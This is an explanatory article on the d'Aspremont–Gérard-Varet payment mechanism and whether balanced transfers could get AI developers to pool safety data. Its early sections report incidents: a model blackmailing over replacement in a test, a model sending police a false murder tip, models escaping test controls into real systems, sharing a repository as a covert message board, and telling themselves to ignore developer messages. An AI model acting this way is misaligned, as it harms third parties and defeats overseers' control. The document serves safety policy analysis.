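# The d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism and the pooling of safety data among AI developers

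## Safety data and why competing AI developers hold it back

The d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism is a system of payments for groups that must make a joint decision when each member knows something relevant that the others do not. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published it in 1979. Each member reports what it knows, receives a payment equal to the average effect of its report on everyone else, and helps fund the others' payments. The payments balance exactly, so the group needs no outside money. Under certain assumptions, each member does best by telling the truth, and the group reaches the decision that is best for its members as a whole.

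The companies that build the most capable AI models each hold private records of how their models have failed, in tests and in use. These records would help competitors avoid the same failures, but sharing them has drawbacks for the holder and brings it little benefit. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told a meeting of leaders that the lessons of serious AI incidents should not stay inside one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Balanced payments among developers could conceivably encourage them to share those lessons, but no published work seems to have applied the 1979 mechanism to this problem.

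### What safety data consist of

Safety data are a developer's unpublished results of safety evaluations and its records of incidents and near misses. A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or could help someone do harm. Anthropic's technical document on Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests of the model's safeguards, honesty, tendency to flatter users, capacity for sabotage and awareness that it is being tested. An incident is an event in which a model caused harm or got past a limit that its developer had set. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's unpublished records, but those that companies later made public give a fair idea of what such records contain.

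In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it faced being replaced. In one run, The Jerusalem Post reported, the model learned from internal emails that a shutdown was coming and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Blackmail or other misconduct appeared in as many as 96% of the scenarios, and other companies' models showed similar patterns. The parts of such an evaluation record most useful to a rival are the wording of the scenarios, the model's replies, the grading rules and the list of remedies that failed. The percentage is the least useful. By May 2026, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic was reporting that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic chose to publish the case, but if a developer fixes the same fault and doesn't share how, its rivals have to work out the solution themselves.

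The incident record concerns Claude Haiku 4.5. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts from the company's report that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. On July 18, 2026, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and wrote in the police tip form there that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

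A model with a perfect score on the blackmail test thus failed in a different way on the open web, which is a reason to pool both kinds of record. A competitor that runs agents on live websites could also apply the lesson the same day by adding one line to their instructions.

Developers run into the same failures. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under evaluation had escaped their controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September OpenAI published six more cases, summarized in Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses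 six new safety incidents* (2026). In one, models in supposedly separate training environments used an internal software repository as a message board. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own summaries to ignore messages from the developer, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The earliest of the six happened in October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI published it.

The value of pooling such records is debatable. Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. If the experts are right, a competent security team would learn nothing new from some of the material, though the message board and the self-addressed instructions look harder to anticipate.

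### Why each developer would rather receive than give

A safety data pool is a common store of data that every contributing developer can use. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. A pool meets the first condition almost perfectly, since reading a record of a failed safeguard leaves it just as useful to the next developer. It meets the second only partly, because the pool's managers could exclude companies that are not members. It is still close enough to a public good to have the usual problem that people are more willing to use such goods than to contribute to them.

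Suppose three developers each hold one record. Each record is worth $4 million to each of the two companies that lack it, and sharing it costs its holder $5 million. If all three share, each gains $8 million from the others' records and loses $5 million by sharing its own, for a net gain of $3 million. If none shares, none gains anything. But a company that keeps its own record while the other two share gains $8 million. Whatever the others do, sharing costs a company $5 million and gives it no new information, so all three keep their records and together forgo the $9 million they would have gained by sharing.

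The cost in that example stands for risks such as regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, warns in its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear these consequences.

A good account of a failure exposes a company to competitors because it also shows how the company works. OpenAI's September reports revealed details of an unreleased model and of its training infrastructure. The most informative part of many records is the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. A rival can learn from this text how to train a better model as well as a safer one, and developers differ in how much of it they let outsiders see. When the UK AI Security Institute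 tested four models for willingness to sabotage safety research, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Liability gives developers another reason to hold back safety data. A document showing that a company knew of a fault is useful to anyone who later sues over it, and if the company has shared the document with a competitor, a court can demand the competitor's copy too.

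The false murder tip gives some idea of how a failure can hurt a developer's reputation. It did no apparent damage to any investigation but still made headlines abroad. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes how the city's police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it. Part of the embarrassment came from the delay, so a company may limit the harm to its reputation by sharing early if it expects a failure to come out anyway, but it has no such reason to share if it expects nobody to find out.

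Finally, redaction takes skilled people's time. Someone has to remove customers' names, working attack methods and anything that would help a person make a weapon, without removing the lesson. OpenAI allows itself six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases involving other companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes three tiers that Forum members have sketched for results on biological risks: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private.

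Developers still share some safety information. OpenAI set up its disclosure process voluntarily, and its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* lists informing other AI developers as one of its aims. A company may also gain when its rivals have fewer accidents, since one bad accident could bring public anger and new rules on all of them. But each company decides for itself what to release. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that there was "currently no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". Laws that require developers to report incidents to an authority may not require them to share the lessons with one another. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds this gap in the European Union's rules.

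### What developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

The nearest existing thing to a pool belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that several large developers set up in 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On March 28, 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share certain information with one another. The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories:

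- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is behind them;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a high degree of autonomy.

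The agreement also limits how recipients may use the material. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. For example, a member may use what it receives to improve its defenses against a known attack, build an evaluation, or generate training data that closes a known safety gap. These limits address the fear of competitive exposure by ruling out use for commercial advantage. They are probably hard to enforce, because engineers cannot simply forget how a rival's safeguard works after reading about it, and the brief describes no method for detecting forbidden uses.

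According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on the first year, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used them to make their models and systems safer. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. The Forum planned a trial of sharing with developers outside its membership. The report does not state how many records members shared, which members supplied them, or what fraction of their holdings they represent. It is good evidence that competitors can exchange some safety data through a confidential channel, but it does not show how much they keep back.

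Two features of the agreement suggest that members keep back a good deal. First, it is voluntary, as the Forum's director repeated to a committee of the US Congress in June 2026, calling it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A member can therefore sign and still withhold any particular record. Second, its scope is deliberately narrow. The false murder tip would fit awkwardly into any of the three categories, because it involved no attack on a model and no capability for large-scale harm. The Forum argues that a focused exchange reaches the teams who can act on it and spares them a flood of low-value reports. That is a reasonable defense of the agreement, but full contribution, in which every developer pools all its safety data, is a different goal.

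The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement include no payments among members for data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* says members' fees fund the Forum, and the annual report puts operating revenue at $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. A copy of the Forum's tax filing on the website Siviq shows $2 million in membership dues and no benefits paid to members, but it covers the year to June 2024, before the agreement existed. Members could have arranged payments privately, but on the public record, a company that contributes no records receives the same material on the same terms as one that contributes a hundred.

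### The vocabulary of payments

If B and C in the invented example each paid A $3 million for its record, A would clear $1 million after its costs, and B and C would each get something worth $4 million for $3 million. But no developer starts out knowing all of these numbers. A has a reason to exaggerate its cost if a higher figure brings a higher payment, and B and C have a reason to understate the record's value if admitting it would raise their payments. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that make it worthwhile for people to reveal what they privately know.

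A developer's *type* is whatever it privately knows that matters to the scheme, such as its cost of sharing or the data it holds. A's type might include the fact that sharing would cost it $5 million rather than $12 million. The difference matters because the other two developers gain $8 million from A's sharing, which is more than the lower cost but less than the higher one.

A *transfer* is a payment that the scheme makes to a developer or takes from it. In the example, B and C each pay A $3 million, so A's transfer is plus $6 million and B's and C's are minus $3 million each. These transfers add up to zero. A scheme has *budget balance* if its transfers add up to zero whatever the developers report. If a scheme paid A $6 million but collected only $2 million each from B and C, it would not have budget balance, and a government or charity would have to provide the other $2 million.

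Economists use two standards to judge whether a scheme gives participants an incentive to report truthfully. The stricter, *dominant-strategy incentive compatibility*, requires that telling the truth be best for a developer whatever the others report. A fixed offer of $6 million for A's record meets this standard, because A should accept if its true cost is lower and refuse if it is higher, whatever B and C report. But whoever sets the price doesn't know anyone's type, and if A's cost is $7 million, it will refuse the offer and keep a record worth $8 million to the others.

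*Bayesian incentive compatibility* is a weaker condition. It requires that telling the truth give each developer its best expected payoff if the others also tell the truth. Suppose the scheme calculates A's payment assuming that B and C will value the record honestly. A then does best on average by reporting honestly, but if A discovered that B always doubled its figures, A might do better by reporting falsely.

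All of this assumes that the developers have joined. A *participation constraint* is the condition that a developer does at least as well inside the scheme as outside it, and how strict it is depends on when the developer can choose. In January, before A knows what failures the year will bring, it may join a scheme that benefits it on average (economists call this stage *ex ante*). In June, A knows that it holds a record that would cost $12 million to share, but not what B and C hold, and it may want to leave (*interim*). In December, once everything is known, A may find that it paid for records it had no use for and wish it had stayed out (*ex post*). A scheme can satisfy the ex ante condition and fail the other two.

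In the 1979 mechanism, payments among participants always sum to zero and honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium. Can such payments lead competing AI developers to pool all their safety data?

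## How the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet payments work

By the late 1970s, economists knew how to pay people so that honesty was best for each of them, whatever the others reported. But those payments usually required outside money or left some over. The 1979 mechanism avoids both problems, but its guarantee of honesty is weaker. An invented example with two AI developers, labs A and B, shows the difference.

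### Two labs and a reason to exaggerate

The labs must decide whether to pool all their safety data. If they pool, each gets the other's records and bears the cost of sharing its own. The difference is the lab's net gain, which only that lab knows. It is $9 million, $3 million or minus $6 million, each equally likely, and one lab's figure gives no clue to the other's. A lab at −6 might hold records that would expose it to an expensive lawsuit. (All amounts below are in millions of dollars.)

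Each lab reports its net gain from pooling, and they pool if the two reports add up to more than zero. If both labs report honestly, this rule gives the highest possible total gain in every case. A +9 lab pools with any lab, because even a partner at −6 leaves a total of 3. A +3 lab pools with a +9 or a +3 lab but not with a −6 lab, since the total would be −3. Two −6 labs don't pool. The total gain averages 6 over the nine equally likely pairs.

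Without payments, a +3 lab has a reason to lie. If it reports honestly, it pools two times out of three and expects a gain of 2. If it claims +9, it pools every time and expects a gain of 3. The lie changes the outcome only when its partner is at −6, and then the liar gains 3 while the partner loses 6. If both labs exaggerate whenever they are at +3, their average combined gain falls from 6 to about 5.3.

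Economists call the effect of one party's choice on others an externality. The +3 lab exaggerates because it doesn't bear the externality of its report. All the payments below work by making the lab bear it.

### Groves and Clarke payments

Theodore Groves developed such payments in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) for a large company whose head office divides resources among its divisions based on what their managers report. A manager who cares only about his own division may lie to get more. Groves added to each division's own profit the profit that the head office expected all the other divisions to make, minus a fixed charge, so that every manager would want what is best for the company.

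If the two labs pool their data, the scheme pays each lab the gain that the other reported from pooling. If the other reported a loss, the scheme charges that amount instead. If they don't pool, it pays nothing. Suppose A would gain 3 from the pooled data. If B reports −6, A would gain 3 from pooling but be charged 6, so A prefers not to pool, and reporting honestly prevents it. If B reports +3, pooling is worth 6 to A, and reporting honestly ensures that it happens.

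A's payoff from pooling is its true gain plus B's report, and the labs pool exactly when A's report plus B's report is positive. If A reports honestly, the labs therefore pool exactly when A's payoff from pooling is positive. This holds whatever B reports, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits Groves and Martin Loeb with proving this for cases where participants can report their preferences in full.

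The difficulty is funding the payments. When both labs are at +9, each receives 9, for a total of 18. On average the payments total 6, which is all the value the pool creates. Two competing labs have no head office to fund them. Groves could set this problem aside because he was describing a single company, where the payments might be "success indicators" for managers and need not be cash.

A sponsor can recover the money by also charging each lab an amount that doesn't depend on that lab's own report, since such a charge doesn't change the lab's incentives. Edward Clarke proposed a version of this in 1971, which economists call the Clarke or pivotal mechanism. It charges each lab what the other would have gained if the other's report alone had determined the decision. Once this charge is subtracted from what the sponsor pays the lab, the lab owes money only if its report changes the decision,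 and it owes the amount the other lab loses from that change.

If pooling is worth +9 to A and −6 to B, B would refuse to pool if it decided alone. A's report changes the decision to pooling, which costs B 6, so A pays 6. If pooling is worth +3 to A and −6 to B, A would pool if it decided alone. B's report prevents pooling, which costs A 3, so B pays 3. If both labs are above zero, or both are at −6, neither report changes the decision and nobody pays.

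Each of the two combinations that involve a payment occurs in two of the nine pairs, so the scheme collects an average of (2 × 6 + 2 × 3) / 9 = 2. It no longer needs a subsidy, but it takes a third of the labs' expected surplus of 6.

### Why the money cannot go back

Splitting the takings equally between the labs would give them a reason to lie. Suppose a lab that values pooling at +3 expects its partner to report +9. If it claims −6 instead, the labs still pool, because 9 minus 6 is positive, but the partner appears to have forced the pool on an unwilling lab and has to pay 6. Half of that goes to the lab that lied, which ends up with 6 instead of 3. Giving the money to a charity with no say in the decision would remove this incentive, but the labs would lose the money.

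No rebate solves the problem in general, because Groves payments are the only ones that make honesty a dominant strategy while always leading to the best decision, and they almost never sum to zero. *Mécanismes bayésiens incitatifs* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 1992), a survey of the field, credits this result to Mark Walker and to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont.

Green and Laffont proved that the payments are unique when participants may have any preferences, and Holmström extended the result to much narrower sets of preferences, as long as one type can change smoothly into another. In outline, his argument treats any payment to A as B's reported gain plus a remainder. If A received only B's reported gain, honesty would be best for A, so a tiny change from an honest report would barely affect A's payoff. If honesty is still best after adding the remainder, the same tiny change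 must barely affect the remainder too. Because this is true at every type, the remainder cannot depend on A's report, which makes the payment a Groves payment.

With two labs, Groves payments can balance only if the total gain splits into a part that depends only on A's report and a part that depends only on B's. Raising A's report from −6 to +9 must then add the same amount to the total gain whatever B reports. In the example, it adds 3 if B reports −6 (from 0 to 3) and 15 if B reports +9 (from 3 to 18), so the payments can't balance. The same problem arises whenever the value of one lab's participation depends on the other's situation, as it almost always does in a joint decision.

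*Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's 1979 paper, mentions an exception for payoffs of a particular quadratic form. D'Aspremont and colleagues add that if each participant has only two possible types, there are balanced payments that make honesty dominant. They warn that economists who assume two types "for simplicity" may change their results completely.

Holmström's theorem doesn't cover the labs in the example, because each has three separate types, but a short argument shows that balanced transfers can't make honesty dominant for them either. Suppose they did.

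1. If B reports +9, the labs pool whatever A reports. A must therefore receive the same transfer for all three reports, or it would pick the one that pays best. Call this transfer *x*.
2. In the same way, B must receive a single amount whenever A reports +9. When both report +9 the transfers sum to zero, so this amount is −*x*. It follows that A receives *x* when A reports +9 and B reports −6.
3. Now keep B at −6. If A reports +3 or −6, the labs stay apart, so both reports must bring A the same transfer. That transfer has to exceed *x* by at least 3, or a +3 lab would claim +9 to get the pool.
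4. So when both labs report −6, A receives at least *x* + 3. With the labs' roles swapped, the same steps give B at least −*x* + 3. Together they receive at least 6, and balance requires zero.

Later work strengthened the general result. Walker's *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions* (1980) showed that in a broad class of problems, any scheme that nobody can manipulate falls short of the best outcome "virtually everywhere", rather than only in a few cases. Hurwicz and Walker's *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (1990) extended this to whole economies, including ones where people only exchange goods, provided the participants don't fall into separate groups with no conflicts of interest between them.

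The loss can matter less when there are many participants. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet cite a result by Green and Laffont that, for a choice between two options, the expected imbalance becomes negligible as the number of participants grows. This is useful for a city voting on a bridge, but the Frontier Model Forum's six members are probably too few for it to help much.

### The 1979 transfers

The failed rebate suggests a solution, because a lab is easier to keep honest when it doesn't know what the other will report. The +3 lab profited from claiming −6 because it knew that its partner would report +9. If it knows only that its partner's three types are equally likely, the same lie earns it 1.5 on average, while honesty earns it 2.5.

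D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet therefore settled for Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires only that honesty be best on average. A can then be paid the average gain that A's report brings to B, taken over all the types B might have, rather than the gain B actually reports. This average is called A's expected externality.

The change matters because A's expected externality depends only on A's report. B can therefore pay it, since B's report doesn't change the amount. A Groves payment to A varies with B's report, so if B had to fund it, B would adjust its report to pay less.

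Theorem 6 of the 1979 paper gives the transfers for any number *n* of participants. The notation is lighter in a companion chapter of the same year, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*. The transfer to developer *i* is

tᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ) − [sum of gⱼ(aⱼ) over all other developers j] / (n − 1)

where

gᵢ(aᵢ) = E [sum of Uⱼ(d(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ); αⱼ) over all other developers j].

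The symbols have the following meanings:

- aᵢ is the type that developer *i* reports, αᵢ is its true type, and α₋ᵢ stands for the true types of all the others;
- d is the decision rule, which takes a set of reports and picks the decision with the highest total payoff according to those reports;
- Uⱼ is developer *j*'s payoff from the decision, before any transfer;
- E is the average over the types that the others might have, using probabilities that all the participants know and share;
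- gᵢ(aᵢ) is developer *i*'s expected externality.

Each developer receives its own expected externality and pays an equal share of everyone else's. Suppose three developers have expected externalities of 6, 3 and 0. Each pays half the total of the other two. The developer with 6 receives 6 and pays half of 3, for a net transfer of +4.5. The developer with 3 receives 3 and pays half of 6, for a net transfer of 0. The developer with 0 receives nothing and pays half of 9, for a net transfer of −4.5.

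The proof that honesty is best takes the position of one developer, *i*, that assumes the others will be honest.

The payment aligns the developer's interest with the group's. The developer's report affects its expected payoff in two ways. It changes the decision, and so the developer's own payoff from that decision, and it changes the expected externality that the developer receives as a payment. Because this payment equals the expected payoffs of all the others, the developer maximizes its own expected payoff by maximizing the expected total surplus. This step requires independent types, because the forecast of the others used to set the payment has to match the forecast that the developer makes once it knows its own type.

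*Why honesty achieves the maximum.* The decision rule picks the option with the highest total payoff according to the reports. If developer *i* and all the others report honestly, this is also the option with the highest true total. A false report from *i* either leaves the decision unchanged or changes it to one whose true total is no higher. This holds for every combination of types the others could have, so it also holds on average.

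Developer *i* also pays its share of the others' expected externalities. This amount depends only on the others' reports, so it does not affect *i*'s incentive to report truthfully.

The payments sum to zero because each developer receives its expected externality, and the other *n* − 1 developers each pay 1/(*n* − 1) of that amount. This is true whatever the developers report, even if they lie, but honest reporting depends on several assumptions.

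The 1979 paper reaches the same result by relaxing one condition on Groves payments. It writes any transfer as the others' reported gains minus a remainder. In Groves payments, the remainder must never vary with the developer's own report. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet require only that the remainder's average not vary with that report, which leaves enough freedom to balance the budget.

### The payments in the two-lab example

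When A reports +9, the labs pool whatever B's type is. B then gains 9, 3 or −6, so A's expected externality is (9 + 3 − 6) / 3 = 2. When A reports +3, the labs pool only if B is at +9 or +3, so the expected externality is (9 + 3) / 3 = 4. When A reports −6, they pool only if B is at +9, so the expected externality is 9 / 3 = 3. The highest report earns A the least because the labs then pool even when B is at −6 and loses from pooling.

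With two labs, each receives its own expected externality minus the other's. If A reports +3 and B reports +9, they pool and B pays A 2. If A reports +9 and B reports −6, they pool and A pays B 1. If A reports −6 and B reports +3, they don't pool, but A still pays B 1.

An honest partner's expected externality averages (2 + 4 + 3) / 3 = 3, so each lab expects to pay 3 whatever it reports. The table gives a lab's expected payoff after all payments for each combination of true gain and report.

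| True net gain | Reports +9 | Reports +3 | Reports −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | **8** | 7 | 3 |
| +3 | 2 | **3** | 1 |
| −6 | −7 | −3 | **−2** |

The honest report is best in every row. For the +3 lab, claiming +9 still brings an extra 1 from more pooling, but it cuts the payment the lab receives from 4 to 2. The three payoffs from honest reporting average 3 per lab, so the two labs together keep the entire expected surplus of 6. The −6 lab expects to lose 2, so it has a reason to refuse to join.

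A comparison with Clarke payments shows where the recovered money goes. Both schemes lead to the same decisions if the labs are honest.

| True net gain | Expected gain from pooling | Expected Clarke charge | Payoff with Clarke payments | Payoff with 1979 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| +3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| −6 | −2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |

Every type does better by 1 with the 1979 payments. The gain is the same for each type because, as Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987) point out in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, the expected externality in a yes-or-no decision of this kind equals a constant minus the expected Clarke charge. In the example the constant is 4, and subtracting the expected charges of 2, 0 and 1 gives expected externalities of 2, 4 and 3. The two schemes therefore give a lab the same incentives on average, and the 1979 payments return the 2 that the Clarke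 scheme collects, half to each lab.

The drawback is a weaker guarantee that labs will report honestly. Suppose A is at +3 and finds out before reporting that B will report −6. If A is honest, the labs stay apart and A receives 4 − 3 = 1. If A claims +9, they pool, and A gains 3 from the data and pays 1, for a total of 2, so A does better by lying. With Clarke payments, A would have no reason to tell this lie, because it would cost A 6. A scheme like the 1979 one would therefore have to keep each developer's report secret until all of them had reported.

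### Arrow's version and later extensions

Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same idea independently. He circulated his paper in 1977 and published it in 1979, and according to Pratt and Zeckhauser he learned of the work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet only after finishing his own. Arrow described his approach as one that "achieves efficiency and avoids the waste of resources in the incentive payments", in return for stronger assumptions about what participants expect of each other. He used calculus and assumed that each participant's private information was a single number that could vary continuously. The proof above averages over types directly, so it needs neither calculus nor that assumption.

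Pratt and Zeckhauser also arrived at the idea independently, at first for a sale between one buyer and one seller. When Zeckhauser presented an early version at Stanford, he offered to sell Arrow a necktie by this method. The audience helped estimate how much Arrow might be willing to pay, and that estimate determined the payment for each possible asking price.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's 1987 chapter extends the payments to cover actions as well as reports. This matters for safety data because a developer has to hand over records as well as describe its costs. In one example, a factory can treat its waste at a cost between 0 and 1 that only it knows. Untreated waste causes damage of between 1 and 2 to a firm downstream, and treatment halves that damage. The downstream firm's expected benefit from treatment is 0.75. If it pays the factory 0.75 for treating the waste, the factory will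 treat it whenever the cost is below 0.75, which is the best rule available if the two cannot communicate.

The chapter also covers decisions made in several stages, as in a pool to which developers add data every year. A developer's early actions can then affect how much it later has to pay towards the others' payments. Pratt and Zeckhauser correct for this by working backwards from the last stage and compensating each participant for the expected effect of its actions on what it later pays.

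The transfers in Theorem 6 are one member of a family. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that, with independent types and smooth payoffs, every balanced scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium and leads to the best decision consists of these transfers plus adjustments. The adjustments must sum to zero, and each developer's expected adjustment must not depend on its own report. The simplest adjustment is a fixed annual fee from one developer to another. In the two-lab example, A could pay B 1 every year without changing what either lab should report. Designers can therefore move money between developers for fairness, for instance from large companies to small ones.

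d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's 1975 conference paper, *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the closest early parallel to a data pool. In it, a group of firms shares an input that, like pooled safety data, all of them can use at once. A central agency asks each firm how much revenue it would earn from different amounts of the input, buys the amount that maximizes the group's total profit, and divides the cost among the firms. The paper proves that the agency can do this while getting honest reports and balancing its budget.

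The agency in the 1975 model buys the input from outside at a known price, whereas AI developers would have to supply the data themselves, each at a private cost. The 1979 theorem can include such costs in a developer's type, as the two-lab example does. But it guarantees only the decision with the highest total payoff, which may not be pooling. In that example, the labs should pool in six of the nine cases and keep their records to themselves in the other three.

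## When full contribution is the efficient outcome

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call a decision "outcome efficient" if it gives the participants the highest total payoff. This total leaves out the central agency that makes the decision and everyone else outside the group, so the decision may not be best for them.

If a rule forced the labs in the two-lab example to pool in all nine cases, their average gain would fall from $6 million to $4 million. With real safety data, whether full contribution is efficient depends on what sharing costs each lab and how much its data add to what the pool already holds.

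### Separate data sets need only a price

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, each hold one data set, and each data set is worth 3 to each of the other two labs, whatever else is in the pool. Everyone knows these values, but each lab's cost of sharing is known only to that lab. A's data set is worth a total of 6 to B and C, so A should contribute if its cost is below 6.

B and C can bring this about by each offering to pay A 3 for its data. A will accept if its cost is below 6, which is exactly when the group gains. The payments balance, and because the offer is fixed, A's best choice is the same whatever B and C do. Nobody loses by taking part, since each buyer pays what the data are worth to it. The general result that balanced payments cannot make honesty a dominant strategy doesn't apply here, because the total gain splits into three parts that each depend on one lab's cost.

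The 1979 formula gives the same payments. Contributing raises A's expected externality by 6, and B and C each pay half of that. If all three labs' costs have the same probability distribution, the formula's other terms cancel out. The labs would already know the price, so they wouldn't need to collect secret reports to calculate it.

Rasouli and Jordan (2021), in *Data Sharing Markets*, prove a related result for firms that sell data to one another. If a seller's total cost is the sum of its separate costs of sharing with each buyer, every pattern of sharing that maximizes total welfare has a set of prices that supports it, and no group of firms can do better by making a separate deal. It is doubtful that costs add up this way in private sales of safety data, because much of the legal risk comes with the first recipient and a second probably adds less. A pool avoids this problem because each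 lab makes a single decision to share with everyone.

### Overlapping data sets

Now suppose the labs' data overlap, so that the first outside data set is worth 4 to a lab and a second adds only 1.

| Labs contributing | Value added by the latest contribution | Total value to the labs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 |
| Two | 4 + 1 = 5 | 13 |
| Three | 1 + 1 = 2 | 15 |

If A contributes alone, B and C each get their first outside data set. If B then joins, A gets its first and C gets its second. If C also joins, A and B each get their second outside data set, which adds only 2 in total, so full contribution is efficient in every case only if no lab's cost ever exceeds 2.

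If each lab's cost is 3, full contribution produces a net gain of 15 − 9 = 6, but two contributions produce 13 − 6 = 7. The labs therefore gain more by leaving one data set out, although the full pool is much better than no pool.

A single price can't achieve that, because any price that attracts one lab with a cost of 3 attracts all three. The value of A's contribution now depends on whether B and C contribute, which depends on costs that only they know. The 1979 payments are useful for this kind of problem.

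Suppose each of three labs has a cost of either 1 or 6, with equal probability. Under the best rule, every lab with a cost of 1 contributes, and if all three have a cost of 6, one chosen by lot contributes. A lab's expected externality is 8 if it reports a cost of 1 and about 3.3 if it reports 6. This difference is large enough that low-cost labs report truthfully and small enough that high-cost labs do too. The labs' total gain averages 8.5, compared with 4.5 if all three always contributed, but all three contribute in only one case out of eight.

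A fixed price does nearly as well even in this case. If every contributor received 5, half from each of the other labs, the low-cost labs would contribute and the high-cost labs would refuse. The outcome would be worse only when all three labs had high costs and nobody contributed. The average gain would be 8.25. The full mechanism may not be worth its extra complexity if labs can roughly estimate what a typical contribution is worth.

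Data sets can also be worth more together than apart. Three near misses at three labs may each look like a fluke, but together they may reveal a pattern. If the first outside data set is worth 1 to a lab and the second adds 4, the three contributions successively add 2, 5 and 8 to the labs' total benefit. If each contribution costs 4, one or two contributions would leave the labs as a group worse off than none, but all three would produce a net gain of 3. Full contribution is then efficient at costs that would make it inefficient if the data overlapped.

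### What research on data valuation shows

Recent work on the value of data sets mostly finds or assumes diminishing returns. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (Bilmes, Bhatt and Das, 2026) proves that common versions of scaling laws, which predict a model's error from the amount of training data, are submodular. This means that an extra item adds no more to a large collection than to a smaller part of it.

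In the simplest of these laws, the error that more data could remove is proportional to *d*^(−β), where *d* is the amount of data and β is a number fitted to experiments. If three labs hold equal amounts of data and β is ½, the first outside data set a lab receives removes 29% of its original error of this kind, and the second removes another 13% of the original. The second is worth a little less than half as much as the first, a smaller drop than the one from 4 to 1 in the example.

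However, the amount of data is a poor guide to its value. Bilmes and colleagues trained models on different subsets of ImageNet-1K, a large collection of labeled images. Small, well-chosen subsets worked better than large, poorly chosen ones at every training budget, even though every subset had the same mix of categories. By analogy, a lab with records of a dozen unusual incidents might contribute more than one with records of thousands of similar jailbreaks.

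*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method. The Shapley value of a data set is the average amount it adds to the groups of other data sets it could join. When there are many owners, this value depends mainly on the data set's size and how it differs from the others in ways that matter for the task. The amount a data set adds to a large group roughly halves when the group doubles in size. The approximation is unreliable for only six or so AI developers, but it suggests that a developer whose failures resemble everyone else's has little to add.

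Two economic models assume diminishing returns. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026), returns diminish even though no two participants hold the same item, because they all sample from the same source. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) assumes that a buyer who already has a lot of data will pay less for more of the same, but allows that a collection of rare and diverse cases can be worth much more.

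No published study appears to measure how much one AI developer's safety data would add to another's. Results about training data may not apply to incident records, because an engineer can read a single report and fix the fault. A second report of the same fault then adds almost nothing, while a report of a different fault may be worth as much as the first. The value of one developer's records to another therefore depends on how often the two sets describe the same faults.

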